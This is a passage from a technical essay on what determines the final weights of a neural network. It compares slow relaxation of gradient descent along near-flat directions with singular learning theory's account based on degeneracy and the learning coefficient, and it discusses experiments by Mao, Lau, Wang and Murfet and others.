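The slope c measures how sloppy the data are. At c = 0.5, each eigenvalue is 61% of the one before, so the eigenvalues fall by a factor of ten every four to five directions. This constant ratio idealizes measurements on CIFAR-10 pixels, text embeddings and recordings of birds, where the eigenvalues drop sharply at first and then spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale over a very wide range.

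The true weights and the initial weights are both random, with standard deviations σ⋆ and σ_w, and no direction is more likely than another. At each step of a run, its errors on the training examples are the coordinates of a point, so the run traces a path. Mao and colleagues compute the covariance matrix of all the points on the paths of a very large number of runs. This matrix is the sum of a part set by the targets and a part set by the initial weights, minus a correction that shrinks as training gets longer.

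The target part describes what the runs have in common. The random initial outputs cancel on average, so the average error starts as minus the correct answer, then shrinks quickly along stiff directions and slowly along soft ones. This produces one curve, shared by all runs, that takes few dimensions to describe. Mao and colleagues prove a bound on how fast the target part's eigenvalues fall. The bound does not depend on the training time, and in their experiments the eigenvalues fall about twice as fast as it requires.

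The part set by the initial weights describes how the runs differ. Summed over T steps at learning rate α, its size along a direction with eigenvalue λ is at most

(σ_w²/α) × min(1, 2Tαλ)/(2 − αλ)

As long as 2Tαλ exceeds 1, this hardly depends on λ. Differences between runs start out large along a stiff direction and vanish quickly, while along a softer one they start out small and last longer, and the two effects cancel. Once 2Tαλ is below 1, training ends before the differences have had time to accumulate, and their size falls in proportion to λ. The changeover comes at about direction number

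ln(2Tα)/c

For c = 0.5 and α = 1, the threshold is ln(2,000)/0.5, or about 15, after a thousand steps and about 29 after a million. A thousandfold increase in computation therefore moves it by 14 directions. With 50 training examples, about 21 directions would still lie beyond it, and reaching the last of these would take more than 20 billion steps. Not all the directions within the threshold have settled either, because a direction at the threshold still has about 61% of its gap left. Twelve directions have closed at least 95% of their gap after a thousand steps, and 26 have done so after a million.

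This result concerns all points along the training trajectories, not only the final models. A direction can contribute to the covariance through differences that existed early in training and had disappeared by the end. For the final models alone, the same assumptions give a variance between runs of

- σ_w² exp(−2αTλ) in the weights along a direction, and
- σ_w² λ exp(−2αTλ) in the training outputs.

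The variance in the outputs is largest at λ = 1/(2αT), which is again the threshold. It is small for stiffer directions because the runs have converged, and small for softer ones because the weights hardly affect the outputs. The variance in the weights stays near its initial value at the soft end of the spectrum. After a thousand steps, direction 30 retains 99.9% of its initial variance in the weights, yet this creates a typical difference of only 0.0007σ_w in the training outputs. The case for starting weights is strongest in such directions, where they persist almost completely but barely affect the training outputs.

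Batch noise does little to change this in the linear model. Mao and colleagues give the noise the same covariance as the inputs, so it is also weak along directions where the slope is weak. With batches of 100 examples, α = 1 and σ_w = 1, the noise typically moves the weight along a direction with λ = 0.0001 by about 0.03 over a thousand steps, compared with an initial spread of 1. In nonlinear networks the noise can be much larger along some directions, and it can hold the weights near particular solutions.

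The phase diagram in the same paper shows how many dimensions are needed to capture 95% of the variance of the trajectory points as the training time T, the slope c and the ratio σ⋆/σ_w vary. When the initial weights are small compared with the true ones, the shared curve dominates, and once σ⋆/σ_w exceeds about 9, fewer than three dimensions suffice over a large region. Larger initial weights, a gentler slope and longer training all tend to raise the number, to 10 and then 30. The trend is not perfectly regular, because for small initial weights the number is higher along a ridge where log T grows in proportion to c than on either side of it.

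### What thousands of training runs have in common

The theory grew out of an experiment on real networks. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) trained 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10. They used fully connected, convolutional, residual and attention-based networks, with three optimizers, several learning rates and batch sizes, and ten random sets of starting weights. They saved each network at about 70 points during training, which gave 151,407 models.

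They measured how far apart the predicted probabilities on the training images were for every pair of models, then looked for a low-dimensional map that preserves these distances. The full space of predictions has 450,000 dimensions. In the later theoretical paper's version of the map, two dimensions capture about 71% of the pairwise structure and fifty capture 98%. The original paper gives 76% for three dimensions. A smaller experiment on ImageNet, a much larger collection of images, gave 84% for three and 96% for fifty. On CIFAR-10 test images the figures were 63% and 95%. The eigenvalues fall off as they do in a hyper-ribbon, the long and progressively thinner shape found in sloppy models.

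The type of architecture had the most effect on the path a network took through this space, followed by the optimizer and batch size. Weight decay and the random starting weights had little effect.

The linear theory predicts that the random start will have only a weak effect on training outputs, because the data quickly override the start along stiff directions and the start barely shows along soft ones. The weak effect is therefore not evidence against the claim that starting weights decide. In a more telling test, the team first trained some networks on random labels, which put them in a very different part of the space, and then trained them on the true labels. Their paths soon merged with those of the other networks. The data can thus erase even an extreme starting point from the training outputs, but the test does not show what the early training did to the weights.

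Another observation weakens the link between the experiment and slow relaxation. Mao and colleagues drew the shortest path from complete ignorance to the correct answers. Natural gradient descent would follow this path, because it corrects for differences in curvature so that progress is not slower along soft directions. Real networks did not follow it, yet the same few dimensions captured most of it too. The team concludes that ordinary gradient methods are not the direct cause of the low dimension. Part of it must come from the task itself.

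### Weight decay and adaptive optimizers

Most practitioners use more than plain gradient descent, and two common additions change the relaxation times.

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In plain gradient descent, this is the same as adding the ridge penalty ½λ‖w‖², where λ is now the strength of the decay. The penalty adds λ to every curvature, so the relaxation time becomes 1/(h + λ). For h = 0.0001 and λ = 0.001, it falls from 10,000 to about 909.

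Weight decay also moves the point towards which the weight relaxes. Suppose the weight starts at 1 and the training loss is lowest at 2. Without weight decay, the weight reaches 1.10 after an effective training time of 1,000. With it, the resting point is 2 × 0.0001/0.0011 = 0.18, and the weight has fallen to 0.45 by the same time. It has relaxed faster, but away from the value that fits the data. (The extension to weight decay in Mao and colleagues shifts the eigenvalues correctly but omits a constant term from the equation for the errors, so it lets them shrink to zero. The formula of Sonthalia and colleagues gives the correct resting point.)

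With weight decay of strength λ, no relaxation time can exceed 1/λ, even along exactly flat directions. After several times that long, the starting weights of a linear model no longer matter in any direction, and the strength of the decay determines the position along the soft directions. The starting weights can decide that position only if training stops earlier or there is no weight decay.

Adaptive optimizers change the relaxation times differently. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Suppose two weights each lie along an eigenvector, with curvatures 1 and 0.0001, and noise from random errors in the answers dominates their gradients. The typical size of this noise is proportional to √h, so in suitable units it is 1 for the stiff weight and 0.01 for the soft one. Dividing by it changes the relaxation rate from ηh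 to ηh/√h = η√h. At η = 0.001, the soft weight's relaxation time drops from ten million steps to 100,000, while the stiff weight's stays the same.

Adam can shorten training along soft directions only when those directions line up with individual weights. If the loss depends strongly on the sum of two weights and weakly on their difference, both weights have similar gradients and Adam rescales them equally, so the relaxation times keep their ratio of 10,000 to 1. How much Adam helps in a real network therefore depends on this alignment, and most soft directions probably mix a great many weights. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Adam runs at later stages of training made up about 55% of the models that had strayed far from the common path. This shows that the choice of optimizer can matter, but the figure does not measure relaxation along any direction.

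### When curvature and features change during training

The main objection to this view is that all these calculations assume that the curvatures and their directions stay fixed. In a deep network they change, because training changes the features, the internal quantities that the network computes from its input.

The formula partly extends to curvatures that change while their directions stay fixed. Yao and colleagues give the general version for the training errors, in which the curvature accumulated over training replaces the exponent ht. Suppose a direction has a curvature of 1 for the first thousand steps and 0.0001 for the next 99,000, at a learning rate of 0.001. Calculated from the final curvature alone, the remaining gap is 99% of the initial one. But the accumulated exponent is 1.01, so if the minimum has not moved, only 36% remains. Measuring the Hessian only at the end of training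 can therefore make a direction look untouched when the data have largely determined the weights' position along it. If the directions also rotate, the accumulated curvature no longer gives the remaining gap.

The fixed-curvature analysis applies directly to extremely wide networks with a suitable initialization, because they behave like kernel methods whose kernel stays constant. Gradient descent also still resembles ridge under some change in curvature. Wu and colleagues cite a proof that for any smooth convex loss, the path of gradient descent and the path of ridge solutions never differ in direction by more than 45 degrees. But the loss of a deep network is not convex, and the networks in practical use learn features, so their kernels change.

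For such networks, the main evidence in favor comes from comparing training paths. Mao and colleagues trained linear models on the same CIFAR-10 images, using either the raw pixels or the output of a fixed preprocessing step, and placed them in the same map as the deep networks. The two groups followed similar paths, and a map built from the linear models alone represented the deep networks almost as well as one built from all the models together. The agreement is incomplete because the linear models, unlike the deep networks, never fitted the training data perfectly. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues offer a possible reason for the similarity in a conference abstract, *A Picture of the Prediction Space of Deep Networks* (2023). They argue that a sloppy spectrum in the inputs gives a deep network's Hessian and Fisher matrix a sloppy spectrum too.

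This is good evidence that the linear theory describes how training outputs evolve. It is much weaker evidence about the near-flat directions, which by definition barely affect those outputs. Two networks could follow the same path on the map and still end up far apart along every near-flat direction. Mao and colleagues say that the networks' predictions are similar but their weights differ vastly.

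In *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks*, Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026) prove that when features change during training, a vanishingly small ridge penalty measured from the starting weights no longer selects the solution that gradient descent reaches. Their smallest example has two weights, a and b, and an output abx. With one training point at x = 1 and a correct answer of 1, every pair with ab = 1 fits perfectly. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant, so from a = 1 and b = 0 it ends at about (1.27, 0.79). The small penalty instead selects the perfect fit nearest to the start, which is about (1.38, 0.72).

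In this example, the starting weights still determine where training ends, but the rule that it ends at the nearest solution no longer holds. Whittle and colleagues propose a different penalty, the squared length of the path the weights travel, and prove that it is equivalent to early stopping under exact gradient flow. Early stopping therefore still acts as regularization when the network learns features, but its effect can no longer be predicted simply from one curvature per direction, because the length of the path depends on the whole course of training.

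In the two-weight example, all the perfect fits give the same output on every input, so it doesn't matter in practice which one training selects. In larger networks it can matter, as Whittle and colleagues point out, because the perfect fits may differ considerably on new inputs. Comparing training outputs is therefore not enough to test the view on such networks. An experimenter would have to change the starting weights or the stopping time and then measure the weights themselves, or the network's outputs on other inputs.

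## The case that degeneracy decides

Singular learning theory gives a different account of where the weights end up, based on how much of weight space each kind of solution occupies. A solution is degenerate if the weights around it can move in many ways with little or no rise in the loss. On this view, the exact starting point and stopping time matter less, and training tends to end at the more degenerate of two equally accurate solutions because far more weight settings implement it.

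### What the posterior predicts along one direction

Bayesian learning does not move a single point downhill. It begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights that holds before any data arrive, and then reweights it by how well each setting of the weights fits. With the logarithmic loss L, averaged over n training examples, the posterior is

posterior(w) ∝ prior(w) × exp(−nL(w))

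With 10,000 examples, a loss that is higher by 0.001 per example makes a setting about 22,000 times less probable.

The formula doesn't include the starting weights or the number of steps. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) suggests an analogy between the prior and the random distribution of a network's initial weights. Under that reading, the two accounts agree about exactly flat directions in a quadratic loss. Along these directions, the posterior is as wide as the prior, and gradient descent leaves each run at its random starting value, which gives the same spread.

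The posterior and gradient descent can give different results along near-flat directions. With n training examples, the posterior along a direction with curvature h has a standard deviation of about 1/√(nh) around the fitted weight. For h = 0.0001 and a million examples, this is 0.1. Gradient descent that starts one unit from the fitted weight and stops at an effective training time of 100 is still 0.99 units away.

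### Volume and the learning coefficient

Let V(ε) be the volume of weights near a solution whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. The learning coefficient λ is the exponent with which this volume shrinks as ε goes to zero:

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

For a single direction, V is a length, and λ is easy to compute.

- If the loss rises as ½hs², it stays below ε for |s| < √(2ε/h). The length is 2√(2ε/h), which is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.
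- If it rises as s⁴, it stays below ε for |s| < ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.
- If it doesn't rise at all, the length is the whole permitted range for any ε, so λ = 0.

| Loss along the direction | λ | Length left when ε halves | Length left when ε falls 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½hs² | 1/2 | 71% | 1% |
| s⁴ | 1/4 | 84% | 10% |
| constant | 0 | 100% | 100% |

When several directions contribute separately to the loss, their exponents add. On AXRP, Murfet gave the example of a model with ten weights whose loss is a sum of eight squares, so λ = 8/2 = 4. A classical statistical model with d parameters and no degeneracy has λ = d/2.

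The curvature h changes the length by a constant factor but does not change the exponent. A near-flat direction with h = 0.0001 therefore adds the same 1/2 to λ as a stiff one with h = 1. The advantage is that λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, as Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. Hessian eigenvalues lack this property, which was the main difficulty with using them to define sloppiness. The drawback is that λ does not distinguish stiff directions from near-flat ones unless it is measured at a finite loss scale.

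Directions can also interact. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) works through the loss a²b² on a square where both weights run from −1 to 1. The loss is zero wherever either weight is zero, so the minima form two crossing lines. For ε = 0.0001, about 5.6% of the square has a loss below ε, compared with 0.008% for the ordinary bowl a² + b². The exponent of ε in the volume is 1/2 instead of 1, and there is an additional factor of log(1/ε). In general, the volume contains log(1/ε) to the power m − 1, where m is a second number called the multiplicity, so here m = 2.

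Murfet finds the theory interesting because different ways of solving a task can have different amounts of degeneracy. He considers these differences more important than generic symmetries, such as rescaling a ReLU unit's weights. Those symmetries exist throughout weight space, so they can't explain a preference for one solution over another.

### The free-energy formula

The posterior probability of a region is proportional to the integral of prior(w) × exp(−nL(w)) over it. Weights whose excess loss is well above 1/n contribute almost nothing to this integral, and weights whose excess loss is well below 1/n contribute nearly in full. The integral is therefore roughly exp(−nL) × V(1/n), where L is now the lowest loss in the region, and V(1/n) is proportional to n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of the integral is called the free energy:

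F ≈ nL + λ log n

Watanabe proved a precise version, which adds a term −(m − 1) log log n and a remainder that does not grow with n. The proof assumes that the loss is analytic (equal to its Taylor series near every point) and that the variance of the log-likelihood ratio stays in proportion to its mean near the minima. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the variance condition is for real data.

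The region with the lower free energy has more posterior probability. If regions A and B have equal loss and B has the larger λ, the odds in favor of A are n raised to the power λ_B − λ_A, ignoring the smaller terms. With a million examples, a difference of 0.1 in λ gives odds of about 4 to 1, a difference of 1 gives a million to one, and a difference of 10 gives 10⁶⁰ to one.

A better fit can outweigh a larger λ. For a million examples, log n is 13.8, so increasing λ by 10 adds 138 units of free energy. Lowering the loss by 138/1,000,000, or about 0.00014 per example, offsets this. Suppose B's loss is lower by exactly 0.00014 per example and its λ is larger by 10.

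| Examples n | B's advantage from lower loss | A's advantage from lower λ | Region with more probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 14 | 115 | A |
| 1,000,000 | 140 | 138 | nearly balanced |
| 10,000,000 | 1,400 | 161 | B |

As data accumulate, the posterior moves abruptly from the simpler solution to the more accurate one, because the advantages of simplicity and accuracy both enter the posterior weights as exponents. Watanabe calls this internal model selection.

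The omitted remainder can be large. For a quadratic direction it includes ½ log h, which lowers the free energy by 4.6 when h is 0.0001 instead of 1. Thirty such directions lower it by 138, as much as the difference of 10 in λ does. The formula becomes exact as n grows with the network held fixed, but a real network may have thousands of near-flat directions and a fixed amount of data.

The theorem also concerns accuracy. As Levine explains, if we average the predictions of all weights according to the posterior, the expected excess error on new data from the training distribution is about λ/n. With a million examples, a difference of 10 in λ changes this error by only 0.00001. For inputs from a different distribution, λ matters only through the solution it selects.

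### Estimating λ near trained weights

Nobody can compute the volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions, so Lau and colleagues estimate the local learning coefficient from a random walk around the trained weights.

1. Train the network and record its final weights w* and their loss.
2. Start a walk at w*. Each step moves the weights slightly downhill on a random batch, pulls them back towards w* with strength γ, and adds random noise. This procedure, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, visits weights roughly in proportion to exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²), with β = 1/log n.
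3. Continue until the loss stops rising, and discard everything up to that point.
4. Average the loss over the rest of the walk and compute

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss − loss at w*)

The estimate works because, in a long walk with a negligible pull, the average excess loss along a quadratic direction is 1/(2nβ) whatever its curvature, a result familiar from the physics of heat. The walk spreads further where the curvature is lower, which keeps the average the same. Multiplying the average excess loss by nβ gives 1/2 for a quadratic direction, 1/4 for a quartic one and 0 for an exactly flat one, which are their correct contributions to λ. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,400, so an average rise of 0.001 in the loss means that λ is about 72.

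Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in succession without any ReLU between them. A formula derived by Miki Aoyagi gives the exact learning coefficient of these networks. The team generated 545 random networks, in six groups with roughly a thousand to a hundred million weights, and compared each estimate with the formula. The estimates were close to the true values across the whole range, both at exact minima and at weights found by stochastic gradient descent. However, the team had to tune the walk separately for each size, and some walks became unstable and failed. The formula also gives the smallest coefficient of any minimum, whereas the walk estimates the coefficient of a nearby minimum. Lau and colleagues expect the two to be close in these networks but have not proved it.

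Murfet was surprised that such a crude sampler worked this well, and he does not extend the result to other networks. Deep linear networks are less degenerate than networks with nonlinear units. He told AXRP that researchers have "basically no idea" whether the estimates are accurate for language models. He trusts changes in the estimate during training more than its absolute value.

The walk also takes longer to relax along near-flat directions, because it moves by small gradient steps. Lau and colleagues warn that a walk that is too short gives too low a value. Their main experiment on real images used ResNet18, a standard image network, on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and most of its walks had 3,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁷. By the end of such a walk, the excess loss along a quadratic direction with a curvature of 1 reaches about 94% of its full value, but with a curvature of 0.01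 it reaches only about 3%. The softer direction therefore adds almost nothing to the estimate, although its true contribution to λ is 1/2.

In that experiment, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to a lower estimated λ and better test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. The learning-rate and momentum results are ambiguous because effective training time also varied. The runs with different learning rates all lasted 30,000 steps, so their effective training time ranged from 150 to 6,000, and momentum lengthens it too. The batch-size runs all had a learning rate of 0.01, 100,000 steps and therefore the same effective training time of 1,000, so stopping time alone cannot explain why smaller batches led to a lower λ.

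### The Patterning experiment

If λ determines which of several solutions with equal loss training finds, changing λ should change the result. Wang and Murfet (2026) tested this in *Patterning* with small transformers that classify strings of parentheses as correctly or incorrectly nested. They took the task and the original networks from earlier work by Li and colleagues.

The strings have up to 40 characters. The training set contains 100,000 correctly nested strings and 100,000 incorrect ones, but no string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in a wrong order, such as "))((". Two rules therefore fit every training example. The Nested rule checks the order, while the Equal-Count rule only compares the two totals. We can tell which rule a network has learned by testing it on the omitted strings. Its accuracy is near 1 if it learned Nested, which correctly rejects them,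 and near 0 if it learned Equal-Count, which accepts them.

Wang and Murfet first looked for training examples that affect one solution's λ more than the other's. A solution's susceptibility to an example is the change in its λ when the example gets slightly more weight. They estimated it by sampling near the trained weights and recording how the loss on the example varies together with the total loss. They did this for 1,024 training strings and compared the three networks that were most accurate on the omitted strings with the three that were least accurate.

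Two kinds of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings are correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. According to the measurements, adding more of these should raise the λ of the Nested solution. "Almost equal" strings have opening and closing totals that differ by two, and closing parentheses tend to outnumber opening ones partway through. Adding more of these should raise the λ of Equal-Count. Both rules reject all these strings, so adding them does not make either rule more accurate than the other.

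Wang and Murfet then built two new training sets, replacing 37% of the incorrect examples with almost nested strings in one and about two thirds with almost equal strings in the other. They measured λ in 15 existing networks on each set and trained 100 new networks per set, from ten random seeds and ten orderings of the data.

| Training set | Intended effect | Measured effect on λ | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
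|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | baseline | 0.310 |
| Almost nested | raise λ of Nested | Nested rose, Equal-Count barely changed | 0.004 |
| Almost equal | raise λ of Equal-Count | both fell, Nested much more | 0.497 |

On the almost nested set, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. On the almost equal set, more networks than before learned Nested. Both results agree with the measured change in relative λ and are the most direct evidence so far that λ is related to which algorithm a network learns. On the almost equal set, though, λ did not change in the way Wang and Murfet had designed. They suggest that their method assumes tiny changes to the data and that this one was too large.

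The results on the original data are harder to reconcile with the posterior. If an accuracy of 0.310 means that roughly a third of the networks learned Nested, the odds were about two to one. With 200,000 examples and equal loss, the free-energy formula gives those odds only if the two values of λ differ by about 0.06. A difference of 1 would give odds of 200,000 to one. Either the two solutions happen to have nearly equal values of λ, or training does not sample the posterior. In both cases, the random seed and the order of the data determined which rule each network learned.

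Another possible explanation doesn't involve λ. An almost nested string violates the nesting rule only in its last two characters, but its totals are clearly unequal. When a training set is full of such strings, counting reduces the loss from the first steps onward, which could steer gradient descent towards Equal-Count regardless of the volume around either solution. Testing this would require a training set that changes the early gradients in the same way without changing the relative λ.

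The values of λ in this experiment are not the zero-loss limit either. With the reported nβ = 100 and γ = 500, the pull towards the trained weights is strong enough that a quadratic direction with a curvature of 1 adds only 0.08 to the estimate instead of 0.5. In effect, Wang and Murfet measured how many fairly stiff directions each solution has, and near-flat directions added very little to the estimate.

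In a second experiment in the same paper, Wang and Murfet used a language model with three million parameters and changed how heavily the loss weighted words that can be predicted from an earlier repetition in the text. Removing these words from the loss almost entirely prevented the circuit that copies repeated sequences from forming, and quadrupling their weight made it form sooner. This is weaker evidence for λ, because under almost any theory a network would fail to learn a pattern that contributes nothing to its loss.

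### Claims about gradient descent and their limits

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the free-energy formula to argue that people who train AI systems may get a simplified version of the behavior they intended, even if the intended behavior has the lowest loss. This can happen because a less accurate solution with a smaller λ can have more posterior probability at a finite n. To apply this to networks, they rely on the hypothesis that the solutions favored by stochastic gradient descent shift during training as those favored by the posterior do when n grows.

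Their main example is Carroll and colleagues' study of transformers that perform linear regression on examples in their input. During training, these networks first approached a general solution with a lower estimated λ and later settled on a memorizing solution with a higher one. This order fits both the degeneracy hypothesis and slow relaxation, in which longer training lets the data fix more directions, so it doesn't by itself favor degeneracy over stopping time.

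The theory's proponents are cautious about extending it from Bayesian learning to gradient descent. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues write that most of its results concern the posterior, and that the weights training finds are not necessarily the most probable ones. Wang and Murfet call the link a hypothesis. Murfet told AXRP that no theorem justifies treating more training steps like more data, and that it is unclear whether the predicted jumps between solutions matter in very large models. He added that when two solutions lie far apart in weight space, knowing which one the posterior favors may be little help in predicting which one training reaches. Levine, who is not arguing for the theory, lists the theory's relevance to gradient descent as a central open question.

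Another concession concerns the word "simple". Lau and colleagues stress that λ measures how hard a solution is for a particular model to represent, which need not match any independent notion of simplicity. They construct a model with one weight w between 0 and 1 and the output

w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x)

where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ a random lookup table. Near w = 0, where the model computes f₂, the squared error rises as w¹⁶, so λ is 1/16. Near w = 1, where it computes f₁, the error is quadratic and λ is 1/2. This model is biased towards the lookup table. A preference for low λ therefore explains a preference for simple functions only if simple functions have low λ in real networks. Lau and colleagues find that plausible, since a network's weights act more like a program than like tuning constants, but they leave it as a question for future work.

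### Does the argument need singularities?

In the blog post *My impression of singular learning theory*, Ege Erdil accepts that degenerate solutions tend to be simple, but argues that one can explain this without singularity theory. He treats the weights as a finite string of bits, as they are in a computer, and counts how many strings implement each function. Suppose a network has 20 bits. If a function needs particular values for only five of them, 2¹⁵ strings implement it, while a function that needs particular values for twelve has 2⁸. A process that picks among equally good strings at random will find the simpler function 128 times as often. Erdil assumes, as the proponents do, that gradient descent behaves roughly like such a process. He therefore objects to the mathematics but doesn't dispute the claim that volume decides which function training finds.

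One commenter replied that his count would be very hard to compute, since it depends on how a computer stores numbers. The same commenter noted that defining λ by volume takes only calculus, and that the difficult geometry is used to calculate it. Another commenter, who largely agreed with Erdil, wrote that the idea that network weights overrepresent simple functions goes back to the 1990s. According to this commenter, singular learning theory adds the claim that volume concentrates at singular points as n grows, such as points where the set of minima crosses itself. The commenter saw no mechanism that would draw gradient descent to such points.

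Much of the discussion concerned a network with two weights, a and b, whose output is abx and whose loss is a²b². Every minimum computes the zero function, so counting functions does not distinguish the crossing point (0, 0) from a point such as (0, 1). In singular learning theory, the crossing point has a modest advantage. Both points have λ = 1/2 and differ only in multiplicity, so the advantage grows in proportion to log n, which is about 14 for a million examples.

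Erdil asked why it matters which weights training selects if they all compute the same function. The reply was that it matters when training stops early. If a run heading for (0, 1) stops at (0.1, 1), the network computes 0.1x. If a run heading for (0, 0) stops at (0.1, 0.1), it computes 0.01x, ten times closer to the right answer. Even in this example, degeneracy helps only if the weights haven't fully settled.

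Erdil answered that his count also favors the crossing point if nearly equal functions count as the same. If all slopes below 0.01 are treated as zero, both weights can range up to 0.1 around (0, 0), whereas near (0, 1) the weight a must stay below about 0.01. He granted that this requires choosing a resolution in advance, and that only singular learning theory describes the limit of infinitely fine resolution, but he doubted that this limit yields any new prediction about neural networks. He argued that if exact smoothness were essential to how networks generalize, they should have become worse when practitioners switched to less precise numbers, and they did not.

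## Degeneracy measured at a finite loss scale

Singular learning theory defines the learning coefficient in the limit as excess loss goes to zero, but training stops before reaching that limit. The loss around a trained network may look flat at the excess loss that training has reached, yet curved at one a million times smaller. One position between the two views is that only the flatness at the larger scale affects where the weights end up.

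### The learning coefficient at a chosen loss scale

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn the idea into a definition. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the algorithm inside a trained network, and they want to know how many of the weights that algorithm really uses. They regard a network that has trained for a finite time as an algorithm plus some leftover noise. Two networks that differ only in the noise should count as the same, so they keep V(ε), the volume of weights with an excess loss below ε, but don't let ε go to zero:

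λ(ε) = ε × d log V(ε)/dε

λ(ε) is the exponent with which the volume shrinks near the loss scale ε. If λ(ε) = 1/4, lowering ε by 1% reduces the volume by about 0.25%.

Unlike the zero-loss coefficient, λ(ε) distinguishes near-flat directions from stiff ones. For example, a model might have one weight that can range from −1 to 1, with the loss lowest at 0. If the curvature is 0.0001, the excess loss never exceeds 0.00005. For any ε above that, every value of the weight has excess loss below ε, so λ(ε) is 0, as it would be for an exactly flat direction. For any smaller ε, λ(ε) is 1/2. If the curvature is 1, λ(ε) is 1/2 for ε below 0.5 and 0 for ε above it.

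Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate the dependence on ε with a single weight and the loss

L(w) = c²w² + w⁴

where c is much smaller than 1. Far from the minimum the quartic term dominates, so V(ε) is about 2ε^(1/4) and λ(ε) is 1/4. Close to the minimum the quadratic term dominates, V(ε) is about 2ε^(1/2)/c, and λ(ε) is 1/2. To find the crossover, note that V(ε) = 2w at the point where L(w) = ε, which gives

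λ(ε) = L(w) / (w L′(w)) = (c² + w²) / (2c² + 4w²)

The two terms of the loss are equal at w = c. There ε is 2c⁴ and λ(ε) is exactly 1/3, so the crossover lies near ε = c⁴. (The paper puts it near c^(1/4), which must be a slip. For c = 0.001 that would be 0.18 instead of 10⁻¹².)

Bushnaq and colleagues call the choice of ε an open problem and suggest basing it on the question being studied. For networks trained from several random seeds, for example, ε could be about as large as the variance between the seeds. They also replace the training loss with a "behavioral loss", the average squared difference between the outputs of the changed network and those of the original. The trained weights are always a minimum of this loss, even if training stopped early, and weights that give different outputs on the training data no longer count as equivalent just because their average errors match. They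 define the effective parameter count as twice the resulting λ(ε). The behavioral loss still uses only training inputs, so a direction that changes the network's outputs only on other inputs adds nothing to this count.

### Gradient descent on the same loss

Suppose a weight with this loss starts at w = 1 and follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Its speed is

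dw/dt = −2c²w − 4w³

At first the quadratic term hardly matters, and without it the solution is w² = 1/(1 + 8t). The weight then reaches c, where the quadratic term takes over, after an effective training time of about 1/(8c²). For c = 0.001 that is 125,000, or 125 million steps at a learning rate of 0.001. The exact solution, which includes the quadratic term, reaches c a little sooner, at about 101,000.

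| Effective training time | Weight w | Excess loss | λ(ε) at that excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.035 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.250 |
| 10,000 | 0.0035 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.260 |
| 100,000 | 0.0010 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹² | 0.332 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.495 |

For any realistic training time, the weight behaves as if the loss were w⁴. The zero-loss coefficient of 1/2 is correct, but it applies only at losses lower than training reaches in that time.

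The Hessian is misleading here too. The curvature at the minimum is 2c², or 0.000002, so the formula for a quadratic loss predicts that 99.98% of the initial gap remains at an effective training time of 100. Only 3.5% actually remains, because the loss is much steeper further from the minimum. In this direction, the weight's final position depends on the stopping time and hardly at all on where it started. A run that begins at w = 2 is also at 0.035 by then, since 1/w² grows by 8t whatever its initial value. The starting point matters only if it is very close to the minimum. A weight that starts at 0.01, for example, is still at 0.0096.

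### One quadratic direction under both theories

Now take a purely quadratic direction with curvature h and its minimum at w*. Let the prior over the weight be a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and draw the starting weights of many training runs from the same distribution. With n examples, and an effective training time t = ηT, the results are:

| | Average weight | Variance |
|---|---|---|
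| Posterior | w* × nh/(1 + nh) | 1/(1 + nh) |
| Gradient descent | w* × (1 − exp(−ht)) | exp(−2ht) |

The posterior barely constrains the weight when nh is small, and gradient descent barely constrains it when ht is small. For h = 0.0001 and n = t = 100, both products are 0.01. In both cases the average has moved about 1% of the distance to w*, and the variance is still 0.99 under the posterior and 0.98 under gradient descent. For h = 1 and the same n and t, both products are 100, and the weight is close to w* in both cases. The posterior still has a standard deviation of 0.1, because the data leave that much uncertainty, whereas the training runs all converge to the same point.

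In practice, n and t may differ greatly. With a million examples and an effective training time of 100, the posterior settles directions with curvatures well above one millionth, while gradient descent settles only those well above 0.01. In the earlier example of 48 directions with evenly spaced curvatures, about two thirds lie between these two thresholds. The two methods can therefore give very different results for individual weights, but only because their thresholds differ. If each example counts only one ten-thousandth as much as normal, the posterior's threshold also rises to 0.01. Physicists call this raising the temperature, and the result is called a tempered posterior.

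### Where two weights interact

The two theories disagree at every temperature when the curvature along one direction depends on the position along another. The simplest case is the loss a²b² from the previous section, where both weights lie between −1 and 1 and the minima form two crossing lines. At the point (a, 0), the curvature across the line b = 0 is 2a², so the valley gets wider towards the crossing. The posterior spreads out in proportion to that width, so its density along the line grows roughly as 1/|a| as |a| gets smaller.

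The width doesn't affect gradient flow. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, so a run that starts at (0.8, 0.6) ends at about (0.53, 0), and training for longer doesn't bring it closer to the crossing. If starting points are spread evenly over the square, about 3.5% of runs end within 0.1 of the crossing. The posterior, in contrast, concentrates near the crossing as the amount of data grows. With a flat prior, the probability that both weights are below 0.1 in size rises from 18% when n is 10,000 to 42% when n is a million. More data has no such effect on gradient flow. Only some other influence, such as the noise in stochastic training, could move the weights along the valley.

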